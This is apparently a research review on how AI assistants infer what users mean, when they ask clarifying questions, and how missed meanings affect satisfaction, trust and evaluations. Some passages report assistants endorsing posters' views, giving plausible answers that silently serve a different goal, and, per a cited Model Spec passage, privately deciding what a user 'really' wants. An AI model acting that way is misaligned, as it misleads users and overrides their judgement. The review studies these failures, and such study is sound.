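*AURA* (2026) comes close to a full comparison between an agent that doesn't try to infer the user's intent, one that infers it, and one that is told it. The agent can look up information about the user's situation, and in each question the user makes a literal request that doesn't state what they really need. Over 100 such questions, adding a step to infer the intent raised the agent's score by 0.07 on a scale from zero to one. In a smaller trial with 25 questions, the agent scored 0.80 when it inferred the intent and 0.86 when the researchers supplied it, a difference too small to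 be reliable with so few questions. Inferring the intent may therefore provide much of the benefit of knowing it, but these are benchmark scores and no users rated the answers.

### When people judge replies to their own messages

*User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test with people's own requests, and its result was less encouraging. Participants wrote their own messages, but each message had to continue a conversation the researchers supplied. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then assigned the message to one of 24 kinds of intent, such as troubleshooting, idea generation or personal advice. Participants accepted GPT-4's choice 90% of the time and GPT-3.5's 75% of the time. Those figures may overstate how well the models recognized intent, because accepting a plausible label is easier than searching a long list for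 a better one.

Participants next compared two replies from the same model without knowing how they differed. One answered the participant's original message, and the other answered a reworded version that stated the intent explicitly. The researchers analysed only cases in which the model had identified the intent correctly and the two replies were within 10% of each other in length.

People tended to prefer the reply to their original wording. They chose it 56.6% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 53.5% with GPT-4, though the GPT-4 result could be due to chance. Bodonhelyi and colleagues call the finding surprising because they had expected rewording to help.

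People may still care whether an assistant catches their meaning. Both replies came from a model that had just identified the intent correctly, so it may have needed nothing beyond the original message. The rewording also added demands that participants had not made. For a factual question, it added a request for a comprehensive response and, if possible, references. Someone who wants to know when a museum opens would be worse off with such a response, even though "factual question" is the right label.

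The study is therefore stronger evidence against stock rewording than against understanding users. But it shows that naming the right intent isn't enough to make people prefer a reply. The results also differ from Hota and Jokinen's in a setting where reply lengths were matched and people judged replies to messages they had written. The two studies differed in too many other ways to tell which of these mattered.

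The most direct way to find out how much people value being understood would be to make an assistant misunderstand on purpose. Neither study did this, but *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) did it with robots. In the paper's example, a person at a desk says, "It's dark in here." In the evening, the person probably wants the lamp on, but in the early morning they may want the curtains open.

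Thirty-two people worked with robots that interpreted their requests either correctly or incorrectly, and that either confirmed their understanding aloud or simply acted. People found communication least effortful when the robot understood correctly and acted without confirming. When it misunderstood and acted without confirming, they had to notice and fix the mistake themselves. Spoken confirmation changed this pattern in tasks where mistakes would have serious consequences.

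In the robot experiment, unlike in the text experiments, the people who made the requests experienced the right or wrong interpretation themselves. But Zhang and colleagues measured effort and mutual understanding, not the perceived quality of a reply. A robot's mistake is also obvious when it opens the wrong curtains, whereas a chat reply can miss the point and still sound helpful. No published study appears to have repeated Hota and Jokinen's experiments, or run an equivalent of the robot experiment, with the leading chat assistants of 2026.

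### What overall ratings can miss

Even a well-designed experiment might find no difference in ratings between very different replies to a user. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were either venting or seeking advice. They removed posts that contained the words "vent" or "advice", so the model had to infer the difference from the content. Its replies to venting were more soothing than its replies to advice seekers, by more than half a standard deviation. The posts differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that a recent model can adjust to what people want without being told.

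The model answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. It was more likely to agree with the poster's view of events when answering as a friend, and more likely to offer another way of looking at them when answering as a therapist. Yet 94 members of the public, who did not know that a model had written the replies, rated the three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from zero to four, the averages were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist.

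This experiment varied the role the model played, not whether it caught the poster's meaning, and the raters were again judging replies to other people. But their scores show that replies with similar ratings can differ in content. In 30 cases, two clinically trained annotators agreed that a reply endorsed the poster's view. A majority of lay raters spotted the endorsement in only 18 of those cases (60%), even though Chi and colleagues had asked them to look for it. The annotators often disagreed with each other about endorsement, so it is hard to recognise even with training.

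Someone venting about a quarrel may want the assistant to agree with them. If it does, a high rating could reflect that it caught what they wanted, but would not show whether it should have taken their side.

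## What do missed meanings cost in satisfaction and trust?

When an assistant misses what someone meant, the consequences depend largely on whether that person notices. Users who notice tend to rate the exchange lower, while those who don't have no reason to mark it down and may be harmed more because they act on the answer.

Suppose someone is giving an old laptop to a colleague and asks an assistant how to delete the photos on it. They want to be sure the colleague can never see the photos, but they don't say so. If the assistant explains how to delete photos from a phone, they will notice the mistake at once and ask again. If it tells them to drag the photos to the recycle bin and empty it, they may give the answer the top rating, even though the colleague might still be able to recover the photos.

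### Satisfaction, trust and reliance

Satisfaction is how well a person thinks an exchange went. Stated trust is how much confidence they say they have in the assistant. Reliance is what they do, such as giving up on the assistant or following its advice without checking.

A failure can change one of these without changing the others. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people rated a faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy but complied with its requests as readily as before. In another robot experiment, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failure. Still, 90% of participants were willing to let the robot try again after one failure,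 and 63% after two.

People's reliance on a chatbot can also change when the quality of its advice doesn't. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) gave 132 students 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds and asked how many they wanted a chatbot to invest. A hidden person wrote the chatbot's messages from a script. Students invested more when the chatbot spoke to them as a friend than when it spoke as a servant, although the researchers had arranged for both versions to lose in the same two rounds.

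These gaps have ordinary explanations. Someone who doubts an assistant may still let it choose the music, because a mistake would do little harm. Someone annoyed by an answer may blame their own wording and trust the assistant as much as before. Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that people often trust chatbots because the chatbots write fluently and seem attentive, without evidence that they are reliable. If so, a fluent answer that misses the point could even increase trust, though Gulati and Oliver did not test this.

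### What Alexa users marked down

The fullest early evidence on satisfaction comes from the Alexa study by Panfili and colleagues. In the fall of 2019, 23 people who already used Alexa at home had 2,279 exchanges with it in a laboratory and rated 1,913 of them. The researchers then looked for exchanges in which Alexa seemed to break one of Grice's maxims:

| Maxim | Possible breaches | Average rating out of five |
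|---|---|---|
| Relation (relevance) | 471 | 2.86 |
| Manner | 109 | 3.56 |
| Quantity | 135 | 4.15 |
| Quality | 7 | 4.71 |

The researchers also give a count of 428 for relevance in their text and do not explain the difference. On either count, breaches of relevance were by far the most common, which mainly reflects what Alexa was bad at in 2019. We can learn more about the users from their ratings. When one participant asked what language people speak in Monte Carlo, Alexa found a place in Portugal called Nossa Senhora do Monte and named Portugal's official languages. The participant rated this answer a two.

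In most of the published examples, Alexa failed to process plain words, so the low ratings reflect irrelevant answers more than missed hints. Panfili and colleagues also give no average for exchanges without a breach, so we can't say how many points irrelevance took off the ratings.

Participants complained when Alexa said too little, but usually not when it said too much. One participant asked about good restaurants in Paris, and Alexa said the first was 4,997.6 miles away. They rated the answer a four and did not comment on the distance.

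Participants were even more generous with false answers. Judging by their average and spread, five of the seven ratings for Quality were fives and two were fours. One participant gave a five to the Texas forecast that Alexa gave for Mordor, saying, "Is that in Texas? I'm gonna say she's right."

The researchers classed this as a false answer, but it began when Alexa misread the question and answered about the wrong place, as it had with Monte Carlo. The person who asked about Monte Carlo could tell that the answer was about the wrong place and gave it a two, while the person who asked about Mordor couldn't and gave it a five.

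Ratings could rise even while Alexa kept failing. One participant asked three times which Seattle Mariners player had hit the most home runs. Alexa first gave the time of the next game (rated one), then said it wasn't sure (rated three), and then gave the team's home run total for that season (rated four). The participant concluded that the statistic might not exist.

Some complaints did not fit Grice's maxims. One participant had said only "set a timer for" when Alexa interrupted to ask how long. The participant called this "so annoying" but still rated the exchange a four. Others disliked unrequested tips. Panfili and colleagues therefore propose another maxim, Priority, under which the human takes precedence in the conversation. Expecting such priority could also affect how people respond to clarifying questions, although the participant setting the timer may have objected to the interruption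 rather than the question.

Panfili and colleagues worked for Amazon, ran the study on the company's campus with a researcher in the room, and paid participants with Amazon gift cards. These conditions may have made the ratings more generous, and one participant refused to give anything below a three. But general politeness would not explain why irrelevant answers scored so much lower than false ones.

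### Misread requests in complaints about chatbots

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, collected similar evidence from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes. Students submitted conversations they thought worth reflecting on, explained what they had wanted, described how it had gone, and rated their satisfaction from one to five. The researchers classified 194 conversations from 25 students. The table leaves out two kinds of failure that each occurred once:

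| Main problem | Conversations | Average satisfaction out of five |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 149 | 4.54 |
| Factual error | 7 | 3.57 |
| Unspecified dissatisfaction | 11 | 3.18 |
| Misread request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Repeated attempts without a usable answer | 10 | 2.60 |

Students rated conversations with a misread request 1.74 points lower than those without a problem. This gap isn't comparable to the quarter-point gain in Hota and Jokinen's experiment, because Ojewale and colleagues counted a failure only if the student's rating or comments signalled one. The failures were therefore bound to have lower ratings, and any misreading that a student overlooked was counted among the 149 conversations without a problem.

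The comparison between misread requests and factual errors is more informative, although it includes only seven factual errors. Ojewale and colleagues think the factual errors scored higher because some students had only partly noticed them. A misread request may be easier to notice because people know what they asked for, even when they don't know the answer. One student pasted in a passage for grammatical analysis and was frustrated that ChatGPT didn't recognise it as a quotation, despite its quotation marks and bracketed ellipses.

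Failures also create extra work for users. Students sent an average of 6.11 messages in conversations that failed and 3.12 in those that succeeded. One student gave up on a coding problem because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". A developer could mistake a long, failed conversation for a sign of interest.

Larger collections of complaints can make misreadings look rare. Among the problems reported by LLM users in *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), misinterpreted prompts make up 1.27% and misinterpreted intent another 0.73%. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the frustrations that users of chat assistants named most often were invented information and censorship. But software engineers in *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025) often complained that the model failed to understand their intent, which the study listed separately from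 incorrect answers. The engineers' requests were often highly technical, which may have made them easier to misread.

Researchers' categories can also hide misreadings. In *WildFeedback* (2024), about 19% of the signs of dissatisfaction in users' messages concern factual errors, and about 50% are requests for a revision. A user may ask for a revision because the model misunderstood, or because seeing a draft changed their mind. None of these studies can show how often assistants misread people, since users can only complain about what they notice.

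### Underestimating what the user knows

People rarely tell an assistant how much they know about a subject, so it has to infer this from how they write. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) uses 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024 to examine what happens when the assistant misjudges a user's knowledge.

Researchers had GPT-4-Turbo place each user on a five-level scale from novice to expert, based only on the user's messages. It then estimated, from Copilot's replies alone, what level of user they seemed to be written for. The replies seemed to be written for someone less expert than the user in 4.2% of conversations and more expert in 57.4%.

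Underestimation was associated with lower satisfaction, but it accounted for only about 3% of the variation in satisfaction scores. The correlation was near zero for simple tasks (r = 0.02) and small for complex ones (r = −0.15). Whether Copilot's answers were less expert than the user accounted for more of the variation, about 11%.

These results are correlational, and the users did not rate anything. A model inferred both their satisfaction and their expertise from the conversation, so the same message could affect both estimates. For example, a user who corrects a factual error in detail will seem both knowledgeable and dissatisfied, even if Copilot's impression of their expertise had nothing to do with the error. People checked the methods used to produce both estimates, but this doesn't remove the problem. Palta and colleagues call for experiments that vary the expertise of the assistant's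 answers, which could show whether talking down to people makes them less satisfied.

### Misreadings that users don't report

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures that ratings and complaints would miss. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. One common kind, which Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, is a plausible answer that serves a different goal from the user's.

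But a user who notices that an answer is useless may close the window instead of complaining. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never replied to the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 50%.

Claude also could not check what users had wanted. It worked from a list of features, such as signs of frustration, that several models had identified in each conversation. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94% of Claude's judgements about whether a conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible, but both models could have misjudged a user's goal in the same way.

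Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the single messages. These models failed much less often, and most of their remaining failures were again invisible. However, users never saw the new answers, so they could not object to them. The result is good evidence that models have improved, but not that today's users overlook the models' mistakes.

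*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of people using LLM assistants for help with complicated software, gives more direct evidence that people overlook mistakes. Participants often followed incorrect suggestions word for word without noticing the errors, and they completed few of their tasks. An assistant that the researchers had adapted to the software performed better than the other one, but people's perceptions of the two did not differ reliably. Not all of the errors were misreadings, but an overlooked misreading could cause the same problems.

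An assistant can make its misreadings easier to spot by showing how it interpreted the question. Setlur and Tory (2022), in *How do you Converse with an Analytical Chatbot?*, studied this with chatbots for exploring data, such as records of the Titanic's passengers. In the first of two studies, hidden researchers produced the replies for 30 participants. Participants who used a voice-only version expected it to repeat part of their question so that they could tell it had understood. For example, "62% of first-class passengers survived" shows which group the chatbot counted, while "62%" alone does not.

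Another 30 people used working chatbots, which failed on 18.2% of typed requests, 24.6% of spoken requests with a screen, and 27.3% of spoken requests without one. Failures included wrong answers that the participant couldn't correct. Some misreadings were easier to fix. One person asked whether elderly passengers had survived, realised the chatbot had guessed what "elderly" meant, and asked again about people over 65.

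Setlur and Tory conclude that trust was critical to keeping people engaged, but they based this on what participants said and did not measure trust. Some participants adapted to the chatbot's limits. One called voice "a bit dicey" and decided to ask only simple questions. Asking only simple questions would reduce failures and might raise satisfaction, but it would make the chatbot less useful.

### Trust after a misreading

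The evidence is much weaker on trust than on satisfaction. Baughan and colleagues, who worked for Google, collected 199 failures from 107 users of voice assistants, interviewed 12 other users, and ran a survey on how different failures would affect trust. The survey asked people to imagine that an assistant they had used made each mistake.

People were more forgiving when their own request had been ambiguous. In one collected example, someone watching a fight asked how old Johnny Walker was, meaning the fighter, and the assistant said the whisky company dated from 1865. Users tended to blame themselves for such failures. One of the Alexa participants said he should have been more specific. A misreading can therefore reduce satisfaction without damaging trust much.

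The interviews also suggest that when users relied on the assistant less, the change was often temporary and limited to one kind of task. They would stop asking the assistant to do whatever had gone wrong, keep using it for simple things such as playing music, and later try the original task again. Baughan and colleagues asked people to recall their use and did not track it over time.

*Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search* (Omodara, 2025) reports a small experiment that measured trust after misreadings and factual errors. Fifty-two people carried out tasks with a scripted banking chatbot, not an LLM. Its misreadings included treating a request to transfer money as a request to see past transactions, and its factual errors included wrong account balances. Average trust fell from 4.0 to 3.2 after misreadings and from 4.5 to 2.5 after factual errors.

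This suggests that a factual error can reduce trust more than a misreading does, the reverse of the pattern in the satisfaction ratings. But participants had to report errors as they found them, so we can learn little from the experiment about errors that people overlook. A wrong bank balance is also more alarming than an unwanted list of transactions, and the results might have been different if the misreading had sent money to the wrong person.

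Some of Omodara's figures also conflict. Omodara describes ethical errors as the most damaging, yet trust was higher after them (3.5) than after factual errors. Average trust after any error is given as 3.9 in one place, but as between 2.03 and 2.62 for each of the three groups in another.

After an error, the chatbot offered an explanation, an apology or compensation. Average trust then rose to 4.15 with an explanation, 3.80 with an apology and 3.44 with compensation, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Everyone received some kind of repair, and the chatbot then performed the tasks correctly, so trust may have recovered more because of the correct performance than because of anything the chatbot said. Omodara does not report recovery from misreadings separately.

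Other recent experiments on repairing trust have mostly used mistakes other than missed meanings. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (2025), for example, 68 people saw an LLM's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third answer. No published experiment appears to have measured both trust and reliance after one of the leading assistants of 2026 misread a request, let alone compared misreadings that users noticed with ones they didn't.

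Research on other failures suggests that apologies have limits. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that robots that failed repeatedly could not fully restore trust by apologising, explaining or making promises, but robots that showed they had improved could become more trusted than at the start. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people broadly preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake, though some found the replies too long. Some of the software engineers were frustrated by an LLM apologising every time they corrected it.

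## Do people prefer an assistant that guesses or one that asks?

People seem to like an assistant that asks a couple of good questions before it answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who had answered two questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than people who got an answer straight away. But the people who had answered questions also checked the assistant's answer less and accepted more faulty answers unchanged.

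An assistant can guess or ask when a request is underspecified, meaning that it lacks the information needed to tell which response would be best. Suppose Priya tells an assistant, "Write a short introduction for my talk." She may want the opening lines of the talk, or a few sentences about herself for the host to read out. The assistant can write the opening lines because that seems the more likely meaning, write both, or ask her which she wants.

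### When a question is worth the trouble

The best choice depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much trouble it would cause. The numbers in this example are invented. If the assistant writes the wrong introduction, Priya loses 120 seconds reading it, realising the mistake and asking again. Answering a question takes her 30 seconds, and picking the right one of two drafts takes 20.

| Invented case | Expected cost of guessing (seconds) | Cost of writing both (seconds) | Cost of asking (seconds) |
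|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance that the guess is wrong | 36 | 20 | 30 |
| 10% chance that the guess is wrong | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| 10% chance, and the assistant emails the text to the host | 360 | Not practical | 30 |

The expected time lost by guessing is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the time the mistake would waste. In the top row, that is 0.3 × 120 = 36 seconds, so asking is slightly better than guessing, and writing both is better still. In the bottom row, a mistake would take Priya an hour to fix because she would have to apologise to the host and sort out the confusion. Sending the host both texts wouldn't help, because the host would then have to work out which one she meant.

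In general, asking causes less trouble than guessing when the chance of a wrong guess is greater than the trouble of the question divided by the trouble of the mistake. That threshold is 30/120, or 25%, for a draft that only Priya sees, and 30/3,600, or less than 1%, for the email. The robot experiment by Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues fits this pattern, because spoken confirmation was extra effort when the robot had understood correctly, except in tasks where mistakes would have serious consequences.

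Real assistants can't calculate this so precisely. Priya may not know what the host expects, in which case a question takes up her time without resolving the ambiguity. The assistant also needs a good estimate of how likely each reading is, which is a different skill from picking the most likely one. The calculation for the draft assumes that Priya notices a wrong guess. If she doesn't, the mistake could be far worse for her than losing two minutes.

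### Grounding

People in conversation deal with this problem through grounding, the process of establishing that they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out the idea in a 1991 chapter. If Tom asks his sister to collect their mother from the station, she might ask, "The north one?" He says yes, and she says, "Okay, I'll leave at six." Her question asks for clarification, and her "okay" acknowledges his answer and shows that she is ready to move on. If she had driven to the wrong station, a phone call to fix the mistake would have been a repair.

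Tom and his sister now agree about the station, so grounding has given them enough shared understanding to carry on. It doesn't guarantee that the rest of their plan is right, and they could still both be wrong about when the train arrives.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Omar Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) compared early chat assistants with people acting as expert listeners. As Zheng and colleagues summarise the result, the assistants produced far fewer grounding acts, such as clarifying questions, than people did and tended to carry on as if they and the user already understood each other.

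*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) analysed logs of people talking to assistants, using GPT-4o-mini to label the grounding acts. The assistants seldom asked for clarification, so users did most of the clarifying and repairing. In a set of conversations between two people, one playing the assistant, both asked for clarification about equally often.

The assistants in the logs acknowledged what users said too much, which could give users a false sense that the assistant had understood. If an assistant replies "Got it, an introduction for your talk!", Priya still can't tell which introduction it will write. An acknowledgement helps only if it shows how the assistant interpreted the request, as "62% of first-class passengers survived" did for the users of Setlur and Tory's chatbots.

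These measurements are now mainly of historical interest. Zheng and colleagues report that LLM assistants increasingly ask questions before answering, citing OpenAI and Anthropic product documentation consulted in September 2026. As assistants ask more questions, the effects of those questions on users matter more.

### An experiment with planted mistakes

Zheng and colleagues recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds for cycling, getting a smart lock installed, planning a night in New York, renting an apartment, buying a car, and arranging a dinner for friends. Every decision had three parts, each combining a stated requirement with a preference that the request left open. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the request didn't specify whether the participant would install it or have someone else do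 it.

Half of the participants got a response as soon as they sent a prewritten request. The other half first answered two questions about the preferences left open in two of the three parts. One question was about who should install the lock.

Each response had a paragraph for each part and was about 200 words long. Of the three responses each participant saw, one met all the requirements and two broke one requirement each. The faulty responses still followed any preference the participant had expressed. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so, but with a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the response with the list of requirements beside the chat. They then either accepted the response or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant.

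| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of seven) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of seven) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of seven) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reviewing a response (seconds) | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |

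All of these differences were statistically reliable, but ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ reliably between the groups. Even so, 81% of those who had answered questions agreed that being asked had made them trust the final response more, so people may be poor judges of what affects their trust.

The questions made people more likely to accept any response, but hardly changed how well they told correct responses from faulty ones. People accepted correct responses 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without the questions, and 24 points more often with them.

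Whether this is a good trade depends on how often an assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two-thirds of the responses were faulty. If only five out of every 100 responses were faulty, and people accepted them at the same rates, asking questions would lead people to accept about 14 more correct responses and fewer than one more faulty one. That would be well worth it if the faults were minor, but perhaps not if one meant losing the deposit on an apartment.

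Some of the extra acceptance was also justified, because responses that follow people's preferences need fewer changes. Participants asked for a change because of personal preference in 19% of cases when the assistant asked no questions, compared with 11% when it did.

However, the comparison favored the assistant that asked. When the assistant had not asked about a preference, the researchers picked one of the two options at random. If a participant had a definite preference in all three parts, a response without questions had a one in eight chance of matching them all, while a response after two questions had a one in two chance. A real assistant would guess the most likely preference, perhaps from earlier conversations, and would probably be right more than half the time. The experiment therefore compares asking with guessing at random, and people might be just as satisfied with an assistant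 that guesses well. Each participant also used only one kind of assistant, so nobody compared the two and said which they preferred.

### Faults near the question

The position of the fault made a large difference. The first two columns of this table cover people who had answered questions:

| Faulty responses (%) | Fault in a part the assistant asked about | Fault in the other part | No questions |
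|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole response unchanged | 60 | 43 | 39 |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 72 | 59 | 57 |
| Named the fault in a request for changes | 23 | 37 | 38 |

When the fault was in the part the assistant had not asked about, people did almost as well as those who had answered no questions. Nearly all of the extra acceptance came from the parts it had asked about. The differences between the first two columns are statistically reliable. There is weaker evidence that questions make people miss more faults overall, because the two groups did not differ reliably in how often they left a faulty paragraph unchanged or named the fault.

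Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is grounding, in which the installation seems settled once the assistant has asked who will install the lock and used the answer, even though the question had nothing to do with the deadline. The other is that people skim the paragraph because it matches what they have just said they want. Participants may also have read faster because they had already thought about the topic, but that wouldn't explain why they felt less need to check.

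The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a tailored answer, since the two always came together. Researchers could separate them by collecting everyone's preferences on a form beforehand and tailoring every response. If the assistant then asked only half of the participants its questions, any difference between the two groups would come from being asked.

At the end, the researchers explained each planted fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People said they had noticed 50% of the faults without questions and 40% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overlooking faults was only part of the problem, because even when people said they had noticed a fault, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Yet 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they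 use AI.

People might check more carefully when the result affects them, as nobody in the experiment would actually have to wait two weeks for a lock. But other kinds of mistakes could be harder to catch. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources.

The results also apply only to good questions. GPT-5 drafted three candidate questions for each part of each decision, and the researchers used the one they rated highest. Participants rated the questions useful (7.7 and 8.0 out of ten) and easy to answer. Zheng and colleagues also review research which found that good questions improved people's performance when searching for information, while poor ones hindered it. Timing may matter as well. One Alexa user found it "so annoying" when the assistant asked how long the timer should be before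 the user had finished the request.

### Why raters may prefer the guess

Zheng and colleagues' participants rated the assistant after seeing how it used their answers to its questions. A rater who sees only the request and the next reply can't see the benefit of a question, which comes later, so the question looks like an incomplete answer.

Suppose 100 raters choose between a draft of Priya's opening lines and the question "Is this for you to say, or for the host to read out?" Seventy of them assume, as the assistant did, that she wants opening lines. To them, the draft is a complete answer and the question seems pointless. If they all choose the draft and the other 30 choose the question, the guess has a win rate of 70%.

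The win rate could well be the same if the assistant were about to email the text to the host, even though Priya would then lose an hour if it guessed wrong. The raters wouldn't face the consequences of a wrong guess, and a forced choice counts a disastrous mistake the same as a trivial one. A developer who trained a model on choices like these would be teaching it to guess, even where a question would save users time on average.

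In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi propose judging a question by the conversation that follows. An ordinary rating judges only the question, but these "double-turn preferences" can also take into account the answer it leads to. In question-answering tests with simulated users, models trained on double-turn preferences did better than models trained on ordinary single-turn preferences. The method could also train a model to decide when a question was worth asking, so it doesn't simply reward asking more questions.

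An answer to a factual question is easier to judge than a response to a request like Priya's, which has no single correct answer. A simulated user may also be more patient than a real one and clearer about what it wants.

Scoring an assistant's question at the end of the conversation can still be unfair if the score is based on the user's satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues' participants saw the whole exchange, and were more satisfied with an assistant whose faulty answers they were also more likely to accept. To score the question fairly, someone also has to check the final answer against what the user asked for.

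### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published guidance on how their models should interpret requests. OpenAI's guidance, the Model Spec, describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

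Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that describes two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases the user did not foresee, which is where it is most needed. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. In the passage's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have already made.

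Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the revised Spec also covers when the model should state its assumption or ask instead of silently deciding. It should do so when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying a bill whose bank details have changed. In terms of Priya's example, the chance that something is wrong may be small, but the mistake would be expensive and asking takes little effort.

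Other rules limit what the model may infer from a person's history. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override the user's explicit instruction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model also shouldn't take a side merely because it infers that the user wants to hear it.

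An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also told the assistant to avoid trivial clarifying questions and to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. If someone pasted an error message without comment, the assistant should assume they wanted an explanation. If the intent was unclear, it should make a safe guess where it could, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate.

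That version also showed how an assistant could limit the harm from a wrong guess. A user asks it to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the user a list of the newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them so the user can recover any they wanted to keep.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic also uses it in training them. It likewise warns against reading requests either too literally or too freely. The two companies share this aim but differ in approach. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and contrasts this with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A rule about changed bank details makes it easier to predict what an agent should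 do in that case, but good judgement may be more useful in the many cases that no rule covers.

Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

Even a model that followed this guidance perfectly would depend on users to read its questions and check its answers. The 2025 Model Spec warned that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically. Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that useful questions can also make people less careful. They propose that an assistant run extra checks on the parts of an answer it has asked about, because users are least likely to catch mistakes there.

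## How does the design of an evaluation change the verdict?

Two models can swap ranks when researchers change what raters know, how raters record their opinions, or how they combine the votes. Raters who see only a request have to imagine who sent it and why. They also tend to favour responses that are longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable. Researchers can correct for some of these biases, but the corrections may also remove real differences in quality.

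### What raters don't know about a request

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, examined 3,580 requests from five collections that researchers use to test models. GPT-4o classed about 76% as open-ended (allowing many different detailed answers), 19% as dependent on personal opinion and 18% as lacking essential information. A request could belong to several classes. An open-ended request isn't always a problem for a rater, but three models agreed that 1,881 requests, just over half, needed more context.

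The researchers had models invent that context as follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the question might be whether the user has high blood pressure, and the answer might be yes. They then compared three conditions:

- **No context:** the models answered the bare request, and raters saw only the request and the responses. This is the usual design.
- **Context for raters only:** the models still answered the bare request, but raters also saw the follow-up questions and answers.
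- **Context for both:** the models received the same context as the raters before they answered.

In each condition, people compared responses from three pairs of models, with 100 requests per pair. Three people judged each pair of responses and could call it a tie. This produced 2,700 ratings across all conditions.

Context made raters agree more. When they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama 3.1 405B, the share of ratings that matched the majority choice rose from 66.0% with no context to 71.3% when raters had context and 74.7% when the models had it too. For the other two pairs of models, the share rose by about three to five points, which could be due to chance.

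Even 74.7% is low on this measure. Three people who each tossed a coin to choose between two responses would average 75%, because at least two of them always agree. If they picked at random among the two responses and a tie, they would average 63%. Most of the disagreement between raters therefore seems to have remained despite the extra context.

The next table shows how often each model won, according to people and according to model judges. The rest were ties.

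| Wins (%) | Judges | No context | Context for raters only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 47.4 / 47.1 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
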